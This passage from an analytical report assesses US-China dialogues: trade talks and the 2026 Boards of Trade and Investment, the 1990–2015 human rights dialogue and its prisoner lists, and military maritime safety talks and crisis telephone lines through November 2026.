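Critics in Congress and elsewhere objected to holding such talks, especially about export controls. They feared that Beijing would lobby against the controls at the meetings, and that American officials would delay new controls to avoid spoiling the next meeting. The administration had given them some grounds for suspicion. A week before Raimondo's meeting in Beijing, it removed 27 Chinese companies from a list that restricted their access to American technology, which The Washington Times (2023) called a goodwill gesture.

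Raimondo insisted that the United States was "not compromising or negotiating on matters of national security", Pakistan Today (2023) reported. She said the exchange was meant to reduce misunderstandings of American policy. Officials defended the groups more generally, saying that regular talks reduced surprises and gave each side a known person to call.

Later events support Raimondo on the main point, since the talks did not hold up major controls as critics had predicted. The Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips in October 2023, less than two months after the exchange first met, and again in December 2024. Officials may still have adjusted the timing or details of some rule for the sake of the talks, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

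The officials' own claim, that the talks helped them know whom to call, is harder to test, and it comes from the people who held the talks. But it is a modest claim, since knowing whom to call does not require either government to change its policy. That was probably a realistic aim for a channel at assistant-secretary level.

### The Bessent–He talks

The 2023 groups ran for about 17 months and lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Neither government seems to have announced their end. That spring Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and Beijing retaliated with tariffs and other measures.

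The two sides began again in Geneva in May 2025. They agreed to cut the new tariffs, and China agreed to suspend or remove the other measures it had taken since 2 April. They also set up a mechanism for further talks, with He Lifeng representing China, and Scott Bessent, the new treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, representing the United States. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) allowed them to meet in either country or a third one, and to arrange working-level consultations "as required". They held their eighth round in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *US, China agree to lower tariffs on $60 billion in goods* (2026), so they had met roughly every two months.

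The tariff cuts that followed Geneva are the best-documented result of these talks, because importers paid the lower rates. But the cuts only partly reversed an escalation that had begun a few weeks earlier. The talks have since helped keep a truce in place, and the latest extension runs to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

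China's promises about rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts, have gone less well. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in autumn 2025 and traded action on fentanyl ingredients for lower tariffs, the White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its export controls on these metals. In May 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages. By September, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries were continuing "to work on" those concerns. Beijing's account of the same summit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), doesn't mention rare earths.

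The wording grew weaker because supply had not recovered. In November 2026 shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 tariff dispute, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. On its own, the 2025 fact sheet gave the impression that the problem had been solved.

### How the two boards began

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up two permanent bodies. The Board of Trade would manage trade in "non-sensitive" goods, meaning those without security implications, and the Board of Investment would give officials a forum for investment disputes. The presidents announced the boards before deciding how they would work. In late July a Chinese official said the two sides were still discussing the trade board's structure and functions (Xinhua, *China, U.S. maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements*, 2026).

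The White House published working procedures for the trade board on 27 September. Bessent and Greer lead the American side and He Lifeng leads the Chinese side. Their deputies should meet at least once a quarter, and the board can create working groups on particular subjects.

Its first project is a matched tariff cut. Each government has approved a list of goods worth about $30 billion a year, based on 2024 trade. The American list has 77 entries, mostly consumer goods such as toys and small appliances. The Chinese list has 1,619, including farm products, coal, cosmetics and medical devices (Mondaq, *U.S.-China “30-for-30” Tariff Lists Are Out, But Rates And Timing Are Not*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that more than 90 percent of the products would return to normal tariff rates. The Chinese list leaves out all soybeans except those for planting, so the soybeans American farmers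 sell in bulk would get no relief. The American Soybean Association said it was disappointed.

So far the lists are an output, because they commit each government only to "consider" lower tariffs, with no rates or dates. Any cut must go through each country's own legal procedures. The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and neither government reported a final agreement, according to Financial Express' *China, US discuss $30 billion in reciprocal tariff cuts*.

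The main obstacle seems to be disagreement over who goes first. On 5 November the Chinese commerce ministry said it would expand purchases of American farm goods only if both governments carried out the tariff cuts. The next day Bessent and Greer urged China, in a video call with He, to honour its existing promises immediately, according to The Korea Times' *US urged Beijing to implement commitments of Busan trade deal, Treasury says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), omits that demand and reports "serious concern" about American trade restrictions.

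When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the Board of Trade had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship". The board had met once, six days earlier, and had not changed any tariffs. Greer had pointed to a fall of about a third in the American trade deficit with China, but that happened in 2025, before the board existed.

Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade* reported that the board's agricultural working group met promptly, in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. China had expected a first meeting by the end of the year. American farmers had also seen one concrete change in May, when China renewed the expired registrations of more than 400 beef plants. But China had reopened its market to American beef in 2017 and later let the registrations expire, so the summit restored access that the United States had lost.

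The Board of Investment has produced less. Bessent said it is meant to give American companies better market access and Chinese companies more predictability, according to The Tribune's *US, China reach consensus on favourable tariff treatment*. The board will not replace the American committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, and several US states have set up their own barriers to Chinese projects, which an agreement between the two national governments cannot easily remove.

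### Doubts about the boards

*The U.S. and China created a new 'Trade Board'* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, criticizes the two-page procedures for not explaining how the board makes decisions, who sets its agenda or who judges whether a government has kept its word. These are real gaps, but better rules might not help much. Phase One had an elaborate complaints procedure, but when Washington finally investigated China's compliance, it used US law instead.

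USCBC (2026), the council of American companies that tracked the Phase One purchases, objected on more practical grounds. It argued that removing discriminatory procurement rules and other barriers in China would help the American economy far more than tariff cuts alone. The JCCT used to deal with these issues, which are much harder to settle than tariffs on individual products.

Simon Evenett of IMD, a Swiss business school, warned that a similar American attempt to manage trade with Japan in the 1980s had raised consumer prices and barely changed the trade balance (Hindustan Times, *China says it has agreed with U.S*). His comparison fits the purchase pledges better than the tariff lists, since lower tariffs would normally reduce prices.

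Other parts of the American government continue to act on their own. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on advanced AI chips. Six days later, USTR released its overcapacity findings and proposed new tariffs, which could reach 40 percent for China if the agency judges consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). The threat may give Beijing a reason to keep talking, but the tariffs could also offset any cuts the board makes.

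### Continuity or a fresh start

Greer presents the boards as new. In television interviews that USTR collected, he said that under Biden "there were no channels of communication that were effective" and that "we have never had a board of trade". The first claim is too strong, since the Treasury and the People's Bank at least agreed how to reach each other in a banking crisis. The second is true of the name, but the JCCT was a standing trade body for 33 years, and it too had a farm group.

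The Chinese side has had a good deal of continuity. He Lifeng oversaw the Treasury groups in 2023, led the Geneva talks in 2025 and now leads the Board of Trade. On the American side, the Treasury has kept a central role, and Bessent and He also head the new AI dialogue. But the Trade Representative has replaced the commerce secretary as the Treasury's main partner, and nearly four months passed between Trump's inauguration and the Geneva talks. The work also shifted from exchanging information to bargaining over tariffs and purchases.

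The 2023 groups are therefore best counted as a mechanism that lapsed with the change of administration, and the boards as part of the talks that began in Geneva. China's commerce ministry places the trade board under that consultation mechanism, according to Yeni Safak's *US unveils $30B China tariff-cut deal details*, and the same three officials run both. The ministry also announced an agreement in principle on financial services in September 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone has resumed the bank-failure exercises.

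## The human rights dialogue, 1990–2015

The human rights dialogue began because China wanted to escape punishment for the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Congress was threatening China's most favoured nation (MFN) status, which kept tariffs on Chinese goods at ordinary rates and needed renewing every year. In August 1989, a UN human rights body passed a resolution against China. According to Kamm, in *As China prepares to resume bilateral human rights dialogues*, it was the only such vote China had ever lost at the UN.

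John Kamm, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Hong Kong, has asked Chinese officials about political prisoners since 1990 and founded the Dui Hua Foundation in 1999 to continue the work. Much of the evidence on the dialogue comes from him and his foundation. They know the cases very well, but they have a stake in showing that such inquiries help.

China had routinely rejected American questions about human rights as interference. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rights Talks With China Mark Policy Shift* (1991) reports that Beijing agreed to receive Richard Schifter, the assistant secretary of state for human rights, when President Bush met China's foreign minister in Washington in November 1990. Critics thought the Bush meeting was too large a concession because it effectively ended the remaining limits on high-level contacts. Schifter arrived in December with a list of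 150 prisoners the United States wanted freed.

An assistant secretary continued to lead the American side, and a director general in China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side in both 2001 and 2015. The director general could not free anyone, so it mattered that police and court officials also attended. A round usually lasted two days and included a visit to a prison, court or place of worship. Translation and Chinese statements took up much of the time. According to Dui Hua's *Means of Engagement*, participants in such dialogues said that a full day gave Western diplomats at most two or three hours to raise their concerns.

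### Nineteen rounds and at least three suspensions

China Daily (2010) counts 13 rounds between 1990 and 2002. A 14th followed in 2008, and five more under Obama brought the total to 19. But the International Campaign for Tibet (2002) called the December 2002 round the 11th, and Kamm remarked in 2004 that nobody at the State Department was keeping count.

| Date | Event | Trigger or occasion |
|---|---|---|
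| December 1990 | First round, in Beijing | Bush's meeting with the Chinese foreign minister |
| January 1995 | Last round for four years | Unclear |
| January 1999 | Talks resume in Washington | Clinton's visit to China in 1998 |
| May 1999 | China suspends the dialogue | NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade |
| October 2001 | Next known round, in Washington | Unclear |
| March 2004 | China suspends the dialogue | US resolution at the UN human rights commission |
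| May 2008 | Talks resume in Beijing | Shortly before the Beijing Olympics |
| 2014 | China suspends the dialogue | Presumably Obama's meeting with the Dalai Lama |
| August 2015 | Last known round, in Washington | Shortly before Xi's state visit |

When China suspended the dialogue over the Belgrade bombing, it also halted high-level military exchanges and postponed arms control talks the same day, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In April, the United States had sponsored a resolution on China at the UN commission, but a motion to take no action blocked it, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Disappointed by UNCHR Failure to Consider China Rights Record* (1999). China had not suspended the dialogue over the resolution by the time of the bombing, about two weeks later.

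In 2004 a resolution was enough to make China suspend the dialogue, which it did on 23 March. A State Department spokesman said this "doesn't bother us" because the last few rounds had led nowhere. No formal round had met since December 2002. But *Engaging China on Human Rights* (Kamm, 2004) points out that officials had held expert talks in March 2004 on people imprisoned for "counterrevolution", so the suspension did stop some useful work.

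The Congressional Research Service's *Human Rights in China and U.S. Policy* dates another suspension to 2014, after Obama received the Dalai Lama. Kamm dates the most recent suspension to 2016 and gives the same reason. He may mean a second suspension or have the year wrong. No formal round seems to have taken place after August 2015, and by early 2023 neither government had tried to revive the talks.

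### What happened to the people on the lists

A prisoner's release is among the clearest outcomes a human rights dialogue can have. American officials gave China the names of prisoners and hoped it would say where they were, treat them better or free them. But China had often freed dissidents for other reasons, as its releases in 1990 show.

That year, before Schifter arrived, the Chinese government announced the release of 881 people detained after the 1989 protests. Refworld's *Events of 1990*, a Human Rights Watch account, notes that the government announced the first 573 of these releases days before a key vote in Congress on protecting Chinese students in the United States. The government named only a handful of those released, and nobody could verify the total. In 1991, the dialogue's first full year, there were no large-scale releases, according to Human Rights Watch's *China and Tibet*.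 The threat from Congress therefore explains the early releases better than the dialogue does.

The first substantial answer to a prisoner list also came outside the regular talks. The State Department gave the Chinese embassy a list in 1991 and heard nothing for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Gave China Prisoner List; Pressure Failed*. China replied when Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing that November, after he had sent more than 800 names. Dui Hua's *Baker List, Craner List* describes a reply that ran the names together without breaks and covered only 17 provinces. The reply still had some value because it listed several Shanghai workers as sentenced when outsiders had believed they had been executed.

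*World Report 1999* describes how Wang Dan, a student leader of the 1989 protests, went into exile in April 1998, after Washington had dropped its plans for a UN resolution that year and before President Clinton's trip to China. The two governments had not held a formal round of the dialogue for more than three years.

The dialogue's best-documented result came from the round of October 2001. Dui Hua had given Lorne Craner, the new assistant secretary, the names of 50 prisoners, and China provided information on more than 90 percent of them. By October 2004, according to Kamm, more than half of these prisoners had left prison, many of them early. They included Ngawang Sangdrol, a Tibetan nun, and Xu Wenli, chairman of the banned China Democracy Party.

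The answers are good evidence that the dialogue worked as a channel, because the Americans presented a list there and received replies. The releases are weaker evidence, because some of the prisoners would have finished their sentences within three years anyway, and Craner and the US ambassador negotiated over important cases between rounds. China also had other reasons to please Washington after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it was preparing for the 2008 Olympics.

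Dui Hua estimated in 2005 that being on a list tripled a prisoner's chance of clemency. A simple comparison of listed and unlisted prisoners cannot prove this, because governments choose which names to submit, and famous or seriously ill prisoners may have different prospects from others regardless of diplomacy. Lists can also be submitted without a dialogue. Dui Hua submitted more than 550 lists between 1999 and 2025, mostly directly to the Chinese government, and says that more than 500 of the people named received clemency.

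Meanwhile, the official channel closed. At the April 2011 round, China gave information on about a third of the cases on the previous year's list but reported no early releases or reduced sentences, according to Dui Hua's *Rights Dialogue*. The day after the round, police released Teng Biao, a human rights lawyer who had disappeared, and detained another lawyer, Li Fangping.

In July 2012 the Chinese foreign ministry department that ran the dialogues decided to stop accepting lists. Dui Hua's *US-China Rights Dialogue* reports that the department's director general took the American list in Kunming a year later but said it would be the last. In 2015 American officials handed over more than 100 names before the talks and again during them, and China did not promise to respond.

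### UN experts and legal exchanges

The most specific commitments came from the December 2002 round. China agreed to invite the UN's expert on religious intolerance and its Working Group on Arbitrary Detention immediately and without conditions, to renew an invitation to the UN's expert on torture, and to receive an American commission on religious freedom. Craner called this "incremental but unprecedented progress" in the U.S. State Department's *China Making Progress on Human Rights, Craner Says* (2002), which gives only the American account.

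By the following August, the State Department was saying China had not met the commitments, according to VOA. None of the three UN visits had happened. The American commission postponed its trip after China insisted that it stay away from Hong Kong, the Southeast Missourian reported in *China ignores pledges on rights, US charges*.

China did allow at least two of the promised UN visits, but late, and after it had suspended the dialogue. The detention group had been to China by October 2004, and the torture expert went some time after that. Kamm notes that China's cooperation with the detention group had been increasing for several years, and the UN bodies were making their own requests.

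The two governments also held a Legal Experts Dialogue from 2003, at which judges, officials and scholars discussed the rule of law. It stopped for six years and restarted in 2011, and Kamm counts seven sessions. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts credit narrow exchanges of this kind with helping to reform criminal justice. By 2015 China had formally abolished "re-education through labour", under which police could detain people without trial, and it was executing fewer people.

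American talks probably had little to do with either change. Chinese reformers had long campaigned against detention by the police, and in 2003 the government abolished one form of it after a migrant worker was beaten to death in custody. European governments did most of the foreign lobbying on executions. The United States and China did not discuss capital punishment at the 2013 round, which did not surprise Dui Hua, since both countries use it.

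China's signing of the main UN treaty on civil and political rights is another doubtful case. China signed in October 1998, when it had not held a human rights dialogue with the United States since January 1995, and it had still not ratified the treaty in 2015.

### Whether the talks replaced public criticism

The most serious charge against the dialogue is that it did harm. Critics argue that China offered closed talks so that governments would stop criticising it in public, and that Western leaders accepted because a scheduled meeting let them tell voters they had raised human rights. Human Rights Watch told Congress in January 1999 that Beijing had so far succeeded in deflecting pressure this way.

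The European record fits this account. The European Union began its dialogue in 1995, and Britain, Norway and other countries followed in 1997. In 1998 European governments decided not to co-sponsor a UN resolution on China, which left the United States to sponsor most later ones alone. Every American attempt failed, and in 2005 Washington announced that it would not try again at the commission's next sessions.

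Beijing evidently thought the resolutions mattered even though they never passed, since it sent about 40 diplomats to Geneva to defeat the one in 2004. That weakens the defence that losing them was no great loss. The charge is weaker against Washington than against the Europeans, because the Americans kept sponsoring resolutions after the talks began and eventually lost the dialogue over one.

Critics also feared that a separate dialogue would keep human rights out of more important meetings. This was apparently China's aim in 2011, when, according to Dui Hua, Beijing agreed to the April round largely to keep the subject off the agenda of the S&ED in May. Kurt Campbell, an American diplomat, had warned that without a successful round the Americans would raise it there repeatedly. After the round, the Americans raised it anyway, in public statements by Vice President Biden and Secretary of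 State Clinton and in a private meeting with Obama. So although a dialogue can replace pressure, a government can choose to use both.

American officials defended the dialogue to the Congressional Research Service as a regular occasion to state American positions, rather than a negotiation, and as only one of several channels. This addresses the complaint that the talks crowded out other diplomacy, but not the complaint that they had no benchmarks and no penalty for failure, so both governments could present the meeting itself as an achievement.

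Kamm made a stronger case in 2004, arguing that officials who say nothing has been achieved discourage the Chinese diplomats who arranged releases and give their own side a reason not to prepare. He accepted that China had used the dialogues for its own ends, and he wanted Washington to demand more in return for them. By 2011 he was ready to change his mind if that year's round produced nothing, according to a New York Times article republished on the website of IRI, an American democracy organisation. Tom Malinowski, who led the American side in 2015, later called the dialogue a waste of time.

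Li Fangping, the lawyer whom police had detained in 2011, still defended the dialogue two years later. He agreed that it achieved little in the short term but thought it made more Chinese people aware of their rights. That would be a benefit, though the talks were mostly secret and awareness was rising for many other reasons.

### Kinzelbach's study of the European dialogue

The best evidence of what happened in closed talks concerns the European Union. *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China* (Kinzelbach 2015) reconstructs the talks from classified EU documents and almost seventy interviews, held in Europe, China and the United States, with human rights specialists, diplomats and other officials. These sources make it much more useful than official statements, which mostly describe the atmosphere of the talks.

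She found that the talks had failed to bring the improvements the EU wanted. After nearly twenty years the participants still disagreed about principles, facts and procedure. The talks had also served as "intensive training" for a small group of Chinese officials, who learned how to counter criticism. Dui Hua's observations support this. It estimated in 2011 that Chinese diplomats spent five to ten years on human rights, while their Western counterparts typically had one or two years' experience.

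EU officials rarely checked the successes they claimed. In 2007 they justified the dialogue internally by citing Chinese statements that executions had fallen sharply. According to Human Rights Watch's *Underestimating Bad Faith* (2014), a favourable book review, nobody asked whether the figures were true or whether the dialogue had anything to do with the fall. The EU also accepted more and more restrictions, and even let Chinese officials decide whom it could invite to its own seminars.

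Some of this was peculiar to the EU, which had more than two dozen member states and a presidency that changed hands every six months. The United States could agree on a single position more easily and was more willing to criticise China in public. But it also got fewer answers over time, so European disorganisation cannot be the main explanation.

In an earlier study, *Human Rights Dialogues as Instruments of EU Foreign Policy*, Kinzelbach argued that China had not yet moved far enough towards accepting human rights norms for persuasion to work, and recommended putting its reputation at risk instead. Her book proposes offering to lift the EU's arms embargo if China reassesses the Tiananmen killings, allows an independent investigation and stops censoring their memory. It is hard to imagine Beijing agreeing, but the proposal at least offers China something in return.

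### Why the talks yielded so little

The United States wanted the dialogue to change how China treated its citizens, while China wanted the meetings themselves, at first to protect its trade status and avoid censure at the UN, and later to smooth state visits and keep human rights out of talks between leaders. Once a meeting began, China already had most of what it wanted, so it had little to gain from further concessions.

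Results depended heavily on what else China wanted. China released prisoners before votes in Congress, a presidential visit or the Olympics. Then Congress made China's trade status permanent in 2000, China joined the WTO in 2001, and the Olympics ended in 2008. A senior Chinese official told Kamm that once sanctions were gone and WTO entry was secure, Beijing no longer felt it needed to hold human rights dialogues or make concessions. David Dollar, a former US Treasury official in Beijing, lists human rights among three subjects on which China did not do what Washington wanted (Dollar, in *Where progress with China is most likely*).

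The talks were also easy to suspend because doing so did China almost no harm at home, and by 2004 the State Department was saying publicly that it would not miss them either. By contrast, when the two governments set up their satellite warning link, both stood to lose from a collision, and cutting the link would have endangered Chinese satellites too.

Both sides may have had something to learn on a few narrower subjects. In 2013 the Chinese hosts took the American delegation to a women's prison in Yunnan. China was then studying UN rules on the treatment of women prisoners, and Dui Hua thought American practice in this area was arguably worse than China's. The Americans criticised the staged scenes of gardens and prisoners performing, and showed little interest in the rules.

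## Military safety talks and crisis telephone lines, 1998–2026

When American and Chinese warships or aircraft meet at close range, one crew's mistake can kill people and start a crisis between two nuclear powers. The two militaries have held talks on avoiding such accidents since 1998, and have added telephone lines for emergencies. China has repeatedly broken off these contacts in protest at American dealings with Taiwan, and later resumed them.

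In November 2026 the two sides were still holding maritime safety talks twice a year. The best-documented result of this work is a set of rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The two governments adopted the rules in 2014, and their officers still review each year how the rules are applied.

### What the three instruments require

The U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), formally the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, on 19 January 1998. They promised to "encourage and facilitate, as appropriate" consultations between their naval and air forces. The countries take turns hosting an annual meeting of two to three days, and an admiral or general leads each delegation. Working groups of specialists study particular subjects, and the two sides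 can arrange a special meeting on a matter of concern.

These obligations are light. Both sides must agree to the agenda and to any special meeting, and a government that cannot take part need only say so in writing. Either side can end the agreement with three months' notice. Apart from an agreed summary, the details of the talks are confidential, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a delegation admitted a mistake or changed its practice.

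Most participants come from the commands that operate the ships and aircraft. Eighteen officials from each side attended the Honolulu meeting in April 2024, and the Americans came from the Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet and the Pacific Air Forces (CNN, 2024).

The Defense Telephone Link of 2008 serves more senior people, including the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and regional commanders, and it can carry video. In practice, one side asks to schedule a call, and the other accepts, declines or does not reply.

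The 2014 rules are the only one of the three instruments that tells crews what to do. The two governments agreed on the rules for ships in November 2014 and added rules for aircraft in September 2015. Crews should keep a safe distance, communicate by radio and avoid actions that could look like the start of an attack, such as aiming a weapon. Much of this repeats existing international practice, and there is no penalty for a breach. The governments also signed a companion document, the *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014), under which they brief each other on matters such as new defence strategies.

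### The collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter intercepting it about 70 miles from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. Diplomats ended the standoff with a letter in which the United States said it was very sorry for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

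The MMCA had been in force for three years, but it neither prevented the collision nor settled the crisis. It did give the two militaries a forum to discuss the accident afterwards. They held a special meeting on Guam that September and an annual meeting in China in April 2002. The joint statement from the April meeting reported both common ground and "remaining differences" (Office of International Information Programs, 2002).

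This time Washington was the more reluctant side. The Pentagon reviewed its contacts with China's armed forces sceptically and resumed them cautiously, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restarted the higher-level Defense Consultative Talks in 2002.

The most important difference was over what the law allows foreign forces to do in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone. The coastal state controls fishing and minerals in this zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the shore. The United States holds that foreign forces may operate and gather intelligence there, while China claims a right to restrict them. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* presents the MMCA as part of an American effort to settle this question.

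If that was the aim, the agreement has failed. It covers what forces do "when operating in accordance with international law", so each government could sign it and keep its own reading of the law. The EP-3 was flying inside the disputed zone, and American planes have continued to fly there.

### Suspensions over arms sales to Taiwan

China suspended military contacts in October 2008 over an arms sale to Taiwan, and the two defence departments resumed policy talks in February 2009. China suspended contacts again in January 2010, when the Obama administration announced a $6.4 billion arms package for Taiwan. The two sides held the maritime talks in Hawaii in October 2010, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates visited Beijing in January 2011.

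Both interruptions lasted months, and neither stopped American arms sales. Beijing may have hoped to discourage larger sales, but outsiders cannot tell which weapons Washington would otherwise have offered. A suspension also let China's leaders show anger to the public at home without using force or hurting trade.

The maritime talks also failed over the agenda in December 2020, when the Chinese delegation did not join a scheduled video meeting. US Indo-Pacific Command accused China of ignoring its agreements, and the Chinese navy replied that Washington had tried to impose the topics. Because the 1998 agreement requires consensus on the agenda, either side can block a meeting by refusing to agree on the topics.

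### The eight channels of August 2022

The table lists the eight measures that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced on 5 August 2022 in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the first clear sign that each channel had reopened.

| Channel | China's action | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | Cancelled | Video call in September 2024 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
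| MMCA meetings | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Return of illegal immigrants | Suspended | Large deportation flight in mid-2024 |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Suspended | Unclear |
| Work against transnational crime | Suspended | Unclear |
| Counternarcotics | Suspended | January 2024 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | November 2022 |

Theatre commanders run the forces in a large region, such as the Chinese command opposite Taiwan. The policy talks bring together defence officials who oversee the whole military relationship. China Daily reported that a Chinese defence ministry spokesman called the measures "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate".

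All three military channels resumed after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to restore them. China had cancelled the MMCA meetings but had not given notice to end the agreement, so officials did not need to negotiate a new one.

China's list of responses to Speaker Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan began with an item on a phone call between theatre commanders, according to the translation in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022). The list did not include the defence telephone link. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a digest of a South China Morning Post report, says that Beijing suspended "the hotline", which probably confuses the link with the commanders' call. The difference mattered little in practice because China mostly refused calls anyway.

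Some of the contacts China cancelled were already barely functioning. Admiral John Aquilino, then the American commander in the Pacific, said in late 2023 that his Chinese counterparts had accepted none of his requests to talk in about two and a half years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On his account, the silence began more than a year before Pelosi's trip. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024) describes the routine defence meetings as largely dormant since 2020 or earlier. The maritime talks were a partial exception. The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021) announced an online session planned for 14 to 16 December 2021.

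One small channel stayed in use during the suspension. In August 2023 American officials briefed China's defence attaché on a new cyber strategy under the 2014 notification memorandum, and that October they briefed Chinese military researchers in Beijing on the Pentagon's latest report about China. Such briefings require no concession from the listening side, and Beijing had an obvious interest in hearing them.

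### The balloon and the unanswered calls

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry declined and later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

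The equipment worked and the ministry knew who was calling, so its refusal to take the call is evidence against the line's usefulness in a crisis, even though the balloon was already in the sea and a call might have changed little.

The refusal was also part of a pattern. The U.S. Department of Defense records that China declined two requests for Austin to call Wei in the first half of 2023, presumably including this one. China then refused meetings with Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, because the United States had imposed sanctions on him. Three Chinese theatre commands ignored calls from the American commander. The only completed call that the Pentagon lists for the year was between the two countries' top uniformed officers in December, after the Woodside summit.

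Refusing a call also sends a message, because a minister who takes a friendly call the day after an incident may seem to treat the incident as closed. The Pentagon concludes that Beijing uses military contacts to reward or punish American behaviour. The timing supports this, since the calls resumed when relations between the presidents improved.

Chinese officers also have limited authority to answer. The defence minister does not command the armed forces, and the Communist Party controls them through political officers who share command of larger units. An officer who answers before the leadership has settled its position risks saying the wrong thing. These constraints could explain hours or days of silence in a fast-moving crisis, but not why regional commanders ignored requests for more than two years.

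China also objects to the safety measures themselves. At the talks of April 2025, its defence ministry blamed American "reconnaissance, surveys and high-intensity drills" around China, according to AP's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security*. On this view, the danger comes from American forces operating near China's coast, and the remedy is for them to leave. Rules that make encounters predictable, and a crisis line that limits the damage when one goes wrong, would make surveillance safer and so encourage more of it.

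The argument is coherent, and the Pentagon accepts part of it, saying that risky Chinese flying is meant to press the United States and others to reduce or stop their operations. But the danger has not stopped American flights, which continued near Hainan after the 2001 collision that killed a Chinese pilot. Chinese forces also operate farther from home than they used to, including on a bomber patrol with Russia near Alaska in 2024, so Chinese crews have more to gain from predictable encounters than they did in 1998.

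### Risky flights before and after late 2023

The main evidence on whether the talks and telephone lines make flying safer is a US count of dangerous intercepts. Intercepts, in which a fighter flies out to identify or escort a foreign aircraft, are routine. The Pentagon calls one coercive or risky when the pilot comes too close, approaches too fast or releases flares in the other plane's path.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* counts more than 180 such intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, said this was more than in the previous decade, according to the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit. Including allied aircraft, the total was about 300.

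In December 2024 the Pentagon reported that China had made fewer risky intercepts of American aircraft since late 2023, but it gave no new number. The drop came at about the time the presidents agreed to resume military contacts, so the talks may have contributed to it.

The timing does not support that explanation well. The increase began in autumn 2021, almost a year before China cancelled the meetings, and the online session of December 2021 did not stop it. The decrease began in late 2023, before the maritime talks resumed in April 2024, so those talks cannot have started it.

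A better explanation is that Beijing ordered both changes. The Pentagon saw signs that the dangerous flying was centrally coordinated, rather than the work of a few reckless pilots. If so, China's leaders could reduce it when they wanted a calmer relationship with Washington, and reopen the talks for the same reason. They did not show the same restraint toward every country. In May 2024, a month after the Honolulu meeting, a Chinese fighter released flares in front of an Australian navy helicopter over the Yellow Sea.

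The Pentagon says it has counted incidents by the same standard throughout, but it keeps the exact standard secret, and China disputes its account of who causes the danger. The total also doesn't account for how often American planes flew near China, so fewer flights could produce fewer incidents even if Chinese pilots behaved the same way. The talks may still have helped maintain the improvement, because officers have used them to discuss actual encounters, which could help crews on each side understand what alarmed the other.

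### The talks up to 2026

The maritime talks have met six times since they resumed:

- Honolulu, April 2024
- Qingdao, November 2024
- Shanghai, April 2025
- Hawaii, November 2025
- Honolulu, May 2026
- Shanghai, November 2026

The meetings were held twice a year, as both militaries intended, and continued despite tensions between the two governments. The Shanghai talks of April 2025 opened on the day President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs. In December 2025 Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion, far more than the package that led China to suspend contacts in 2010, but the delegations still met in May 2026.

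The arguments have hardly changed. After the November 2025 round, the Chinese navy criticised American patrols near Taiwan and in the South China Sea, according to Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. In its statement on the May 2026 meeting, the navy again condemned "close-in reconnaissance", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

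The latest maritime safety talks took place from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi held their summit in Shenzhen. The delegations reviewed a year's use of the 2014 rules and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Contacts between commanders have recovered more slowly. Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor, met the head of China's Eastern Theater Command in Canada in August. UA.News describes it as the first such meeting in two years.

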